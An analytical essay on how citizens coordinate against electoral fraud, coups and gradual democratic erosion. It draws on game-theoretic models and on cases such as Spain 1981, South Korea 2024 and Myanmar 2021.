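In the colour revolutions of 2000 to 2005, mass protests over disputed elections removed the leaders of Serbia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan and kept the government's candidate from taking office in Ukraine. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) draws on Joshua Tucker's 2007 argument about these protests. Many people may have serious grievances against an abusive government for years without acting on them. Electoral fraud gives them a focal point, because each person can be more confident that others will protest at the same time.

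A driver who refuses to pay a bribe faces the policeman alone and will most likely have to pay a bigger one, whereas a stolen election gives millions of voters the same complaint on the same night. This fits Fearon's theory well and helps explain why people who had put up with corruption for years protested when they did. But the four revolutions are a selective sample because they all succeeded, and in all four countries the army and security services refrained from armed attacks on the crowds. Protesters also came out in Belarus after the election of March 2006, but Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power, so fraud may bring people together without making them strong enough to win.

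Little and colleagues model the election result differently, as only a public signal of how popular the incumbent is. The result equals his true popularity plus any fraud and random error, and in the basic version everyone knows how much fraud there was. No rule in the model forces an incumbent who loses to leave. He steps down if he expects protests large enough to make staying worse than leaving.

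Each citizen knows only her own opinion of the incumbent, and uses the election result to judge how many others would join a protest. Suppose that opinions are negative for people who dislike him and positive for people who like him. Under the model's formula, with one set of invented costs, a citizen would protest almost alone only if her opinion were below −5, but would join a protest that nearly everyone attended if it were below −1. Citizens with opinions between −5 and −1 are Ingham's conditional defenders.

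Polarisation reduces the number of people whose decision depends on what they expect others to do. If personal feelings about the leader weigh ten times as heavily in the decision, the two cutoffs move to −0.5 and −0.1. Almost everyone's opinion of the leader is then strong enough to determine their choice, so expectations about the crowd make little difference.

If citizens pay enough attention to what others will do, some middling election results could lead to either a huge protest or a small one, depending on which they expect. A legal rule can settle which one they expect. If the rule requires an incumbent to win 50 percent of the vote, everyone expects a large protest when an incumbent with less tries to stay, so an incumbent with 49 percent leaves before one starts. Little and colleagues find that a rule can work this way when elections are informative and citizens are not too polarised.

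Otherwise, the incumbent leaves only when the result reveals enough discontent, which Little and colleagues call semi-democratic turnover. The vote share below which the incumbent leaves may have nothing to do with the law. It would fall, for example, if protesting became more dangerous. In Algeria's parliamentary election of 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front finished the first round with more than twice the vote of its nearest rival, and the army cancelled the second round. Little and colleagues take this to mean that a result good enough to win under the rules was not good enough to force a transfer of power.

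Algeria is also a hard case for Fearon's argument that an election calendar helps people coordinate resistance, since the army publicly cancelled a scheduled vote and kept power. Many opponents took up arms, in a civil war that lasted about a decade, but they did not dislodge the army. This looks like the danger Fearon added in 2011, that a faction which controls the soldiers would rather fight.

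In Fearon's theory, citizens revolt because the ruler has broken a rule that they all expected each other to defend, whereas in Little and colleagues' theory, they may protest simply because they have learned how many others dislike him. The colour revolutions fit both explanations, because the fraud broke a rule and the evidence that the opposition had really won also showed how unpopular the government was.

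A better test would be a case in which a popular ruler cancels an election he would have won easily. A revolt would support the view that people respond to the broken rule. If an unpopular ruler fell after a narrow but honest victory, that would support the view that they respond to his unpopularity. The two accounts are similar where elections are informative and polarisation is low, because the 50 percent mark is then the focal point.

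### Fraud too subtle to coordinate against

Fearon calls subtle electoral fraud the "potential Achilles' Heel" of his solution. If citizens receive different signals about whether the published totals are true, they are back in Maria's position, with suspicions but no way of knowing who shares them. He adds that rulers often undermine democracy in steps too small to give a clear signal for revolt. They ban an opposition figure or charge him with a crime, buy a television station, fill the electoral commission with supporters, and pad the vote in places where it won't be too obvious. Writing in 2006, he used Putin's Russia as his main example.

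A ruler who works this way can hold elections on schedule, so nobody sees a cancelled vote, but the count no longer reliably shows what voters think. In the model of Little and colleagues, as elections become less informative, citizens find it harder to agree on what a result means, and eventually the legal threshold can no longer coordinate them.

The Monkey Cage's *Electoral Fraud* (2009), a post on a political science blog, suggests that leaders in the post-communist region learned from the colour revolutions to falsify elections before election day. This fits the shift toward what Bermeo calls strategic manipulation, but it is a guess about what those leaders were thinking. If that guess is right, the protesters' success made later fraud harder to protest against.

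Fearon hopes that election monitors can supply the missing signal. Opposition parties cannot easily supply it themselves, because voters learn nothing from a fraud complaint by a party that makes one after every defeat. Hyde and Marinov (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that such routine complaints also give leaders in new democracies little reason to run clean elections, since they are likely to be accused either way. Reputable international observers can change that, because their critical reports help citizens coordinate against a government that cheated and their favourable reports discredit protests by "sore losers".

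If the argument is right, protest should be more common after critical observer reports and less common after favourable ones. That pattern would only partly support the argument, because observers presumably criticise the worst elections most harshly, and those elections might have provoked protests anyway. According to Fearon, reports by foreign and domestic monitors helped set off the mass protests in Ukraine in 2004.

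Susan Hyde used the Armenian presidential election of 2003 as a natural experiment, because election observers were spread across polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, did almost 6 percent worse on average at the stations they visited. This is good evidence that observers deter some cheating where they are present, but it doesn't show whether their reports help citizens coordinate afterward.

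Domestic organisations could play a similar role. In the 2011 version, Fearon shows that a ruler may prefer to commit to fair elections when organisations can observe and announce how discontented the public is. The ruler's alternative is an autocracy in which he provides some public goods and still faces an occasional damaging revolt. He therefore has a selfish reason to tolerate such organisations, but only if he cannot silence them or buy them off.

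Monitors can also add to the confusion. Fearon cites the democracy scholar Thomas Carothers, who warned in 1997 that the growing number of monitoring groups often produced muddled signals, and that calling an election "free and fair" takes a good deal of judgement. If one delegation condemns a vote and another approves it, citizens who distrust the result cannot be sure which report their neighbours believe. A ruler who expects criticism might therefore invite friendlier observers too.

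## Why a coup tells everyone the same thing at once

People deciding whether to protest can never be completely sure that others will join them, even when every monitor agrees that the vote count was false. They can still act together if their doubts are small enough, and how small depends on what each person would gain from a successful protest and lose in a failed one.

### How much doubt people can bear

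A simple example is a country of 100 citizens, where at least 60 must protest to stop the ruler. For a citizen who objects to what he has done, joining a protest that succeeds is worth 1, joining one that fails is worth −3, and staying home is worth 0. If she thinks the protest will succeed with probability p, joining is worth p − 3(1 − p) to her on average. This is negative when p is below 3/4, so she joins only if she is at least 75 percent sure of success.

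Suppose the ruler signs a law that lets him replace judges on vaguely worded grounds. Seventy citizens object, ten more than they need to win. But they don't know how many others object, and each thinks the total is equally likely to be 40 or 70. Even if an objector assumes that all the others will turn out, she gives the protest only a 50 percent chance of success, so joining is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 to her. All seventy therefore stay home, although they would have won if they had all protested.

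Now suppose that he instead sends soldiers to close parliament and announces on television that he will rule by decree. The same 70 people object, but each is now 95 percent sure that at least 60 others object and would join if they expected others to. If they expect one another to join, joining is worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 to each of them. This change doesn't require anyone to think worse of the ruler than before.

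The coup makes a second equilibrium possible, in which the seventy resist, but they may still stay home if each expects the others to.

Each person's decision also depends on what they think the others believe. Suppose Maria is 95 percent sure that 70 people object, but thinks everyone else still considers 40 and 70 equally likely. She expects them to stay home, so despite her own confidence, she stays home too.

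### Why private messages may not be enough

Maria could try to fix this by texting Tomás. He could text back to confirm, and she could confirm that she got his text. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that even a very long chain of such messages can leave two people unable to act if any message might get lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin 1996) explains the result through an older puzzle about two generals.

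The two generals are camped on separate hills. They win if both attack while the enemy is unprepared, and any other attack fails. Winning is worth 1 to each general, and a general whose attack fails loses 3, as in the example of the citizens. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a messenger, the second general sends one back to confirm, and they keep confirming until a messenger gets lost. Suppose the enemy is prepared 20 percent of the time and one messenger in ten gets lost.

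If the second general hears nothing, either the enemy is prepared (probability 0.20) or the enemy is unprepared and the messenger was lost (probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The first is much more likely, so he doesn't attack.

Suppose the first general has sent his message and had no reply. Either his messenger got lost (probability 0.10) or the reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), so he thinks it about 53 percent likely that the other general has heard nothing and will stay put. He therefore stays put too. The second general, if he has received one message but no further confirmation, has the same worry about his own reply, and the same reasoning applies to each later message. Even after twenty successful messages, when both generals know that the enemy is unprepared and each knows that the other knows, many levels up, neither attacks.

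The generals would do better with a single message and no replies, because with replies each general learned to wait for one. The first general sends the message and attacks, and the second attacks if he receives it. The first is 90 percent sure that it will arrive, more than the 75 percent he needs, so they attack together nine times out of ten when the enemy is unprepared.

Morris and Shin admit that generals who used the endless scheme would be "exceptionally foolish". But they add that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found the same unravelling in a more natural setting, where two people each get their own slightly inaccurate reading of the situation. Citizens judging a government from their own experience are in a similar position.

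Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed how to measure how close people are to common knowledge. People have common belief in a fact at a chosen level of confidence, say 90 percent, if everyone is at least 90 percent sure of it, everyone is at least 90 percent sure that everyone is that sure, and so on. This holds if an event has occurred that always makes everyone at least 90 percent sure both that it has occurred and that the fact is true. The arrival of the single message is such an event. In the endless scheme, the generals never reach common belief even at 50 percent. Ingham's approximate common knowledge is similar but replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone".

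Two people who could coordinate with common knowledge can usually also coordinate with common belief, if the level of belief is high enough. For these generals, the threshold is 75 percent. Morris and Shin describe two situations in which coordinating on common belief is harder, and both are relevant to protest.

Two generals can fail to attack together because they are unsure about timing. Suppose messages always arrive, but some arrive at once and others after a short delay, and the generals' clocks don't agree. A general loses 3 for each second he attacks alone and gains 1 for each second they attack together. The first general wants to start a little later than the second, in case his message was slow, and the second refuses to start before the first. No pair of plans satisfies both, so neither ever attacks. If they could both read the same clock, they could solve the problem by agreeing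 on an hour.

The other concerns the number of options. The generals, now at peace, want to meet somewhere on a long street, at the open-air bar if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. Each moves his choice slightly toward the other end in case the forecast is wrong, and then has to allow for the other's adjustment. After all these adjustments, the only stable plan is to go to the same spot whatever the weather. If this carries over to politics, citizens could coordinate on turning out when the ruler closes parliament, but might be unable to coordinate on resisting him in exact proportion to how badly he behaves.

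### What people can see in a coup

A coup happens on a particular day, and people often name it after the date. Spaniards call the attempt of 23 February 1981 "23-F". Citizens don't have to wonder whether they should have responded last year or should wait until next spring, so they avoid the problem of the generals with mismatched clocks.

When soldiers surround a parliament, a palace or a television station, people who want to resist also know where to go without arranging it, much as Schelling's students knew to go to Grand Central. People can usually recognise the violation without legal training, because almost everyone knows that colonels may not dismiss a government and that a president may not send troops to stop legislators from meeting.

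The last ingredient is a public signal, usually an announcement on every channel. The plotters generally make it themselves, which seems odd, because they are advertising a serious crime to everyone who might stop them.

### Why plotters need an audience

In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers often treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

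An officer who backs the losing side may be imprisoned or executed, and he may get his soldiers killed. He therefore wants to join whichever side the other officers will join. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh interviewed many participants in seven coup attempts in Ghana, and most told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Successful coups tend to be quick and to involve little bloodshed, partly because few officers see any point in fighting once they agree on who is winning.

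Plotters need to make their victory look inevitable before they have won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A broadcast that all the commanders hear together would do this better than private phone calls to each one. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* (2016), Singh advised listeners to be wary of reports that "the military" has taken over, because the fight is usually between factions of the army and the phrase helps one faction claim to be the whole army.

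Plotters cannot easily hide a coup from the public, because the broadcast they use to persuade soldiers also reaches citizens. Citizens learn from it that somebody has broken the rules, which might bring them together. But they also hear that the army supports the plotters, which might keep them at home.

Tyson and Smith's *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (2018) models a related situation, in which a regime's opponents and supporters each have to coordinate among themselves. The regime falls if the number who rebel exceeds its underlying strength plus the help it gets from supporters. Even supporters who know privately that the regime is strong pay close attention to bad public news, because their safety depends on how less informed opponents react to it. Tyson and Smith conclude that a regime can't secure its supporters just by reassuring them in private. If plotters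 who have just seized a capital are in the same position, a visible crowd could make their soldiers hesitate.

Whoever controls the broadcast therefore has the advantage, and that may be the government. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Singh argues that Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. Much of what Yeltsin's side said was untrue, but it created a shared expectation, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament building because they feared their men would disobey.

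Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is harder for Singh to explain. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and broadcast a statement, as he would have recommended. But President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk through a mobile phone, the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh replied that the plotters had made their announcement badly, because they had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face is risking his life on the outcome, which gives other officers reason to think he expects to win. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, since almost any failed coup will have had some flaw in its message.

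In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar complaint about one of the Ghanaian cases. Singh says that plotters nearly succeeded in 1967 because they controlled the flow of information, but by his own account the attempt collapsed when officers loyal to the government arrested them. Rabinowitz also suggests that plotters may find it easier to get on the air, and to sound convincing, where the government has already lost the army's respect. In that case the broadcast would be partly a result of the plotters' strength.

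Orbach thinks Singh underrates the importance of beliefs about who deserves obedience. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised and others wavered until Emperor Hirohito ordered them to put down the revolt. Most officers considered the emperor's authority sacred, so none could expect the others to defy him. Although Orbach presents this as evidence against Singh, the two explanations fit together, because shared beliefs about the emperor determined whose announcement could coordinate the army.

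### Spain, February 1981

Spain had been a democracy for only a few years when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 armed Civil Guards into the lower house of parliament at 6:23 in the evening. The deputies were voting on a new prime minister, and radio listeners heard the gunfire live. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into the streets.

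The plotters let other commanders believe that King Juan Carlos supported them. The lie was well chosen because the king was commander-in-chief and had been picked as successor by Francisco Franco, the dictator whom many officers still revered. For several hours the king and his staff telephoned the regional commanders to tell them that he opposed the coup. A commander who took such a call knew the king's position but couldn't be sure what his colleagues had heard or whether they believed it.

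The king appeared on television in military uniform at about a quarter past one in the morning and said he would not tolerate the attempt. Every officer now knew that the others had seen him say so. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday. Singh told On the Media that the king defeated the coup with that broadcast.

That may overstate the broadcast's effect. The phone calls had already kept most commanders from joining the coup, and Milans was nearly alone by the time the king spoke. The calls show why a private message from a trusted person can work when only a few people matter. The king needed to reach about a dozen senior officers, and most of them were used to taking orders.

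Most ordinary Spaniards spent the night at home listening to the radio. Huge crowds marched for democracy four days later, when the danger had passed. Spain therefore supports the version of the theory in which officers must coordinate, but offers little evidence about whether a mass of citizens would have coordinated too.

### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's elected president, attempted a self-coup on the night of 3 December 2024. Shortly before 10:30 p.m. he went on television without warning and declared martial law, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. Most Koreans would have known what martial law meant, because the country had last lived under it in 1980, when soldiers killed many civilians in Gwangju.

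Within half an hour, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung asked citizens over a livestream to come to the National Assembly. The leader of Yoon's own party called the declaration wrong. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control, but the television stations kept broadcasting.

Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and legislators, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed over the fence. Around midnight, special forces began landing by helicopter. Thousands of people had gathered outside by then, and some blocked military vehicles. Staff piled furniture against the doors while soldiers broke windows to get in.

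Shortly after 1 a.m. all 190 legislators in the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers began to leave soon afterward, and at about 4:30 a.m., about six hours after his first announcement, Yoon said he would lift the decree.

The Korean constitution made coordination unusually easy. It requires a president to end martial law if a majority of all the members of the Assembly demand it, which meant 151 of the 300. Legislators therefore knew where to go, what to do there and how many of them it would take, and so did the people outside who were helping them in. The legislators could also count each other, whereas the citizens in the example of the 100 have to guess how many strangers will turn out.

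Singh worried in 2016 that social media spread information quickly but privately. A livestream with a visible audience count is closer to a broadcast, because viewers who watched legislators climbing the fence could also see that a great many others were watching.

Yoon also failed for other reasons. Polls put his approval at about 20 percent, and the opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, enough to pass the demand without any votes from his party. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and none fired on the crowd. With a popular president, a friendly Assembly or a more willing army, the same announcement might have had a different result.

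The agreement of that night also did not last. Some people who had agreed that Yoon must withdraw the decree evidently disagreed about whether he should lose his office for it. On 7 December nearly all of his party boycotted a vote to impeach him, which failed for lack of a quorum. A second vote succeeded a week later, with 204 in favour. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul district court found him guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

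### Clear coups that succeed

The plotters lost in Spain and South Korea, but many others have won. The encyclopedia article *Coup d'état* cites a dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne that counts 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. If coups reliably brought people out to stop them, the success rate would presumably be much lower.

The success rate of coups is a poor measure of how well people resist, because plotters choose when to strike. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the rate mainly reflects how much risk they will accept. Suppose plotters act whenever they have at least an even chance of success. If citizens become much better at resisting, some plotters will give up and the rest will wait for a better moment. There will be fewer coups, but about half of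 them may still succeed.

The number of attempts should then be more informative than the share that succeed. On the Media, also drawing on Powell and Thyne, reported a fall from roughly twelve attempts a year in the 1960s to three or fewer by 2016. Plotters may have come to expect more resistance, but richer economies, better-paid armies and the end of the Cold War could also explain the fall. The decline did not continue everywhere, since soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023.

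Capozza also doubts that crowds matter much. In his model, arms, command and closeness to the centre of power decide a coup, and adding more unarmed people achieves nothing. Singh likewise concluded that street protest rarely stops a coup. Orbach thinks that Turkey in 2016 should make Singh reconsider, and South Korea is a second reason to do so, although in both countries parties helped the crowds and the soldiers were divided or reluctant.

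Myanmar shows what can happen without that help. Early on 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet, the army detained Aung San Suu Kyi and other leaders of the party that had won by a landslide. The army announced a state of emergency on its own television channel. The violation was obvious, and people did coordinate. They beat pots and pans at eight o'clock every evening, doctors and civil servants went on strike, and within weeks hundreds of thousands of people were marching.

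The army stayed largely united and opened fire. Its forces had killed more than 500 people by the end of March, according to a Burmese monitoring group, and many protesters then took up arms. The army lost control of much of the country in the civil war that followed, but it kept the capital and the largest cities. From December 2025 it staged elections without Suu Kyi's party, which it had dissolved.

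If Myanmar had been the example's 100 citizens, people would have known after the coup that 70 or more of them objected, but an army willing to shoot would have raised the number needed for a protest to succeed to 90. It would also have increased what a citizen loses by joining a protest that fails. If that loss is 19 instead of 3, she has to be 95 percent sure of success before she will join. Many people in Myanmar protested at far worse odds, so they can't all have been weighing the risks as the citizens in the example do. Some were probably ready to resist whatever others did.

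Elsewhere few people objected in the first place. Crowds in Gabon's capital celebrated in August 2023 when soldiers removed President Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for more than fifty years. Officials had just declared him the winner of a disputed election. Thousands also rallied for the officers who had overthrown Niger's elected president a month earlier. Singh recalls that many Pakistani liberals welcomed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 because they thought he was saving them from an Islamist government, though they soon changed their minds.

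Polls taken before a coup are a poor guide to how people will react to it. The reviewer for Good Authority had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most people there told pollsters they rejected military rule. She withdrew the argument after Singh pointed out that people in Mali had supported a coup despite similar opinions beforehand. Someone can oppose military rule in general and still prefer a particular group of soldiers to the current president.

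A crowd that cheers a coup is also a public signal. A Gabonese democrat who watched the celebrations on television learned that many of her neighbours would not join her, and that anyone else who shared her doubts was watching the same pictures. Public events can show a coup's opponents that they are in the minority as easily as they can show them that they are in the majority. A coup still gives its opponents a much better chance of acting together than a vague law does, but whether they resist, and whether they win, depends on their numbers and on what the soldiers do.

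## Why step-by-step erosion gives no shared signal

An elected ruler who removes the limits on his power over several years never has to announce it on television. People learn of the changes at different times, often from sources their neighbours distrust. Fearon's remark that such steps are too small to signal revolt covers several reasons why people might not react. Some make it harder to coordinate, and others leave fewer people wanting to resist.

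### Steps with an innocent reading

Rulers usually give a respectable reason for each step. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* mentions Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), which said it had to replace judges who kept ruling its policies unconstitutional. Another example is a proposal, inspired by Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán, to monitor organisations that receive money from abroad and also criticise the ruling party's misuse of public funds. A citizen who dislikes foreign meddling could support that monitoring without wanting to silence anyone.

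These reasons may not persuade many people. In survey experiments in Poland and the United States, democratic-sounding justifications did little to raise support for attacks on democracy. But a pretext can still hinder resistance if Maria, who sees through it, suspects that Tomás believes it.

Politicians, judges and journalists have the same trouble. According to a report by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, people who defend democracy are prepared for obvious threats such as violent takeovers, but they often disagree about whether a threat exists when it comes through mechanisms that look legal and democratic.

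A newspaper, court or anti-corruption office could settle the matter if both sides trusted it, but the ruler can accuse it of bias. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) describes research on what happens when citizens doubt a watchdog's motives. An honest watchdog might then wait for stronger evidence before it criticises anyone. Honest criticism becomes rarer, so a larger share of the accusations people hear comes from biased watchdogs, and people have more reason to dismiss every accusation.

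If people fail to resist because each step can be explained innocently, then those who disagree about a prosecutor's motives should still be able to unite against a cancelled election. A ruling by a court that both parties trust should also help them unite much more than another accusation from one side would.

### How honest disagreement reduces trust

Ingham argues that disputes over unclear acts also make it harder to resist clear ones later. He focuses on actions of uncertain legitimacy, which are permitted acts whose permissibility is not approximate common knowledge. His main example is the Republican Senate majority's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. No written rule required hearings, but the US Senate had a long custom of holding them. Senate Democrats had earlier left some of President Bush's federal court nominees without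 hearings, so Republicans could argue that the custom had already lapsed. Ingham assumes for the sake of argument that it had, but many people still thought the Republicans had broken the rules.

Honest citizens who think such an act breaks the rules will denounce it, and those who think it is allowed will accept it. Partisans who care only about winning would also split this way. To honest objectors, people who accept the act therefore look like partisans excusing their own side, while the objectors look like bad losers to honest people who accept it. Both groups conclude that fewer of their fellow citizens than they had thought would put the rules above their party. If a ruler later cancels an election, they expect less help and are less willing to resist, though all of them still want to defend democracy.

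In an invented country of 100 people, 80 are honest conditional defenders and 20 are partisans who support whatever the government does. The government does something permitted but unclear. Half of the defenders see nothing wrong with it, so 60 people accept it and 40 object.

Maria is one of the objectors. She thinks the violation is obvious enough that only a quarter of honest people would miss it, so she expected 40 people to accept the act, 20 of them honest and 20 partisan. When she sees 60 accept it, she concludes that the country has about 47 partisans and only 53 honest people. If it takes 60 people to stop a ruler, she now thinks that a protest against a cancelled election would fail, even though 80 people would be willing to join.

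Maria loses trust because she overestimates how clear the rule is. If she had known that half of honest people would accept the act, she would have expected 60 to accept it and would not have thought worse of anyone. Ingham's argument therefore seems to depend on people underestimating how reasonable the other reading is, which is plausible in a polarised country. His example is someone who sincerely believes that Special Counsel Jack Smith had too little evidence to charge Donald Trump over the 2020 election. This person could conclude that the prosecution's supporters misjudged the evidence, but is more likely to suspect that they don't care about the rule of law.

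Uncertainty can also lead people to resist when they shouldn't. Most Americans had to rely on other people's reports to judge whether the 2020 election was fair, and Trump convinced many of his supporters that it was not. Ingham points out that the coordination theory would predict the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 from people who believed an election had been stolen.

An aspiring autocrat has reason to look for acts of uncertain legitimacy, because they let him divide the people who might unite against him without breaking a rule. A politician who expects to lose office someday has reason to avoid such acts, since fair elections are his safest way back. Ingham calls this restraint forbearance but accepts that it can sometimes do more harm than good, as when prosecutors who hold back encourage the next attempt to subvert an election.

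Ingham's argument is theoretical, and he offers no data showing that trust falls in this way. He suggests survey experiments in which people learn that others accepted an illegitimate act, and are then asked whether they still expect those others to resist future abuses. A better test would follow the same people from an ambiguous dispute to a later, clear violation, to see whether those who lost trust were also less willing to protest.

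He also assumes that people are more willing to protest when they expect a larger crowd, but he notes that this may not always hold. He cites a study of Hong Kong by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, which found that students who learned that more of their peers planned to join a protest march became less likely to go.

The closest evidence for Ingham's view comes from *The Subversion Dilemma*. In a study of 1,973 people, American partisans who most feared that the other party would subvert democracy were the most willing to support subverting it themselves. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, partisans became more committed to democratic norms after the researchers reduced these often exaggerated fears. This suggests beliefs about the other side can change how much people respect the rules. But the experiments did not test whether an ambiguous act had caused the fears, or whether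 participants became more willing to protest.

### No obvious place to stop

People might agree on every fact and trust each other completely, and still not know when to act. Schelling discusses this problem as "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The phrase goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who boasted of cutting away his rivals slice by slice in the late 1940s. In Schelling's example, a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. Each step goes only a little further than the last, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

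The parents could have enforced a rule that their child keep his feet dry, because being dry is different in kind from being wet, while water at his knees differs only in degree from water an inch higher. Schelling similarly argues that two armies can both recognise a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, but a limit of "some gas" leaves them to work out how much, where and against whom.

Suppose a ruling party is filling a fifteen-member court with loyalists, one seat at a time, and everyone knows how many it has appointed. Many citizens would protest at the sixth appointment if they expected others to join them, and the same is true of the seventh and the eighth. But nothing makes the sixth a better moment to protest than the seventh, so each citizen can reasonably wait for the next appointment.

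More information about the court would not solve this problem. If the lack of a stopping point is what prevents resistance, we should expect people to resist at natural breaks, such as a cancelled election or the arrest of an opposition leader, even if quieter measures have already done more damage. We should also expect rulers to tend to stop just short of these breaks. Opposition parties might create a break by announcing in advance that they will all call a strike over the eighth appointment. That would work only if people believed them, and the parties might disagree about which appointment to choose.

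Schelling was mostly writing about governments that watch each other closely and can each respond alone. The difficulty should be worse for a large population, because even if one person firmly decides to stop the ruler at the eighth judge, others won't know to do the same.

### Telling a reformer from an aspiring autocrat

Citizens can also know exactly what a government has done but not what it plans to do next. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that is either an ideologue or a closet autocrat. An ideologue reforms institutions only to change policy. A closet autocrat wants the same policies but also wants power for its own sake. Either might begin with a reform that gives the government more control over the courts, and citizens must then decide whether to keep it in office.

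In Grillo and colleagues' model, citizens accept reforms up to a limit, which is higher when they want policy to change and lower when they think closet autocrats are common. In one equilibrium, ideologues and closet autocrats both propose the largest reform that citizens will accept. Because the autocrat copies the ideologue, citizens learn nothing about the government from its proposal and may regret keeping it in office.

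Suppose a court reform makes a voter 2 units better off if the government is an ideologue and 10 units worse off if it is a closet autocrat. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an autocrat, her expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so she supports the reform. A neighbour who thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to lose 1.6 and opposes it. They value democracy equally and disagree only about the government's intentions.

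Voters could avoid this risk by rejecting every reform that would help an autocrat. But they would also lose changes they wanted from an honest reformer, so they have good reason not to be too strict.

*Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) applies the idea to Poland. After communism ended, the Constitutional Tribunal struck down laws that would have exposed judges who had collaborated with the communist secret police. When PiS took power in 2015 and began to replace judges, it said it was finishing the removal of communists. In 2018 protesters interrupted President Andrzej Duda with chants of "Constitution". He replied that many people felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law.

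Nalepa found in survey data that people could strongly support the rule of law and still approve of PiS, particularly if they saw the court reforms as part of this overdue reckoning. Chiopris and colleagues also report that a survey experiment in Poland supported their model. Both findings come from scholars who helped develop the theory. Nalepa also found signs of the polarisation that might lead people to support a leader they knew to be an autocrat, so her survey does not settle which explanation matters more.

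If citizens are unsure what a ruler really wants, he should lose supporters when they find out, even if he does nothing new. Those who supported him for his policies should be the most likely to regret it. In the model, this happens without any coordination failure, because the electorate is treated as a single decision maker. People who are still unsure about the government do not yet want to resist. Their doubts also make coordination harder for people who have made up their minds, who cannot tell how many others have done so.

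### Relief after a partial retreat

Citizens judge a leader partly by comparing what he did with what they expected. Grillo and Prato use this in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* to explain how an attack on democracy can make a leader more popular with people who dislike such attacks. When the leader first challenges a democratic norm, citizens lower their expectations because he might go much further. If he then backs off partway, they feel relief.

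Suppose a citizen's payoff is 10 if the leader respects the rules, 8 after a limited attack on them and 2 after a full one. Once he challenges them, she thinks both kinds of attack are equally likely, so she expects 5. If he then stops at the limited attack, she gets 3 more than she expected. If this relief counts as much as the payoff itself, she rates him at 8 + 3 = 11, higher than the 10 he would have earned by respecting the rules. If he carries out the full attack, she gets 3 less than she expected and rates him at 2 − 3 = −1.

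In the model, relief therefore leads some leaders to retreat and gain support when they would otherwise have made a full attack. It leads others to challenge rules they would have left alone, so that they can retreat. Grillo and Prato find that this strategy works better when citizens are unsure what the leader wants, because they can then believe that he might make a full attack.

Their theory predicts that a leader's approval will fall after the challenge and recover after the retreat. They find this pattern in Britain in 2019, when Boris Johnson had Parliament suspended for five weeks before a Brexit deadline. In polls, 46 percent opposed the suspension and 30 percent supported it. Johnson's net approval fell from −7 percent in late July to −18 percent in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful on 24 September, and Johnson said he would respect the verdict. By the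 end of October, his net approval was +2 percent.

In Turkey in 2019, Erdoğan's party had a mayoral election in Istanbul annulled after narrowly losing it, then accepted a bigger defeat in the rerun. His net approval fell from −2.2 percent in March to −6.6 percent in April and rose to +1.3 percent by September. In Poland in 2016, more than 100,000 people protested against a near-total ban on abortion that many PiS legislators supported. The party's popular support fell from about 40 to 35 percent, then recovered to 38 percent after it stopped backing the bill.

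These cases fit the prediction, but relief may not be the reason. Johnson reached a new Brexit deal in October 2019, which could have raised his approval by itself. A court forced Johnson to retreat, and voters in Istanbul left Erdoğan little choice but to retreat unless he was prepared to overturn a second election. Grillo and Prato picked these episodes as illustrations, so it is unclear how often approval recovers after a retreat.

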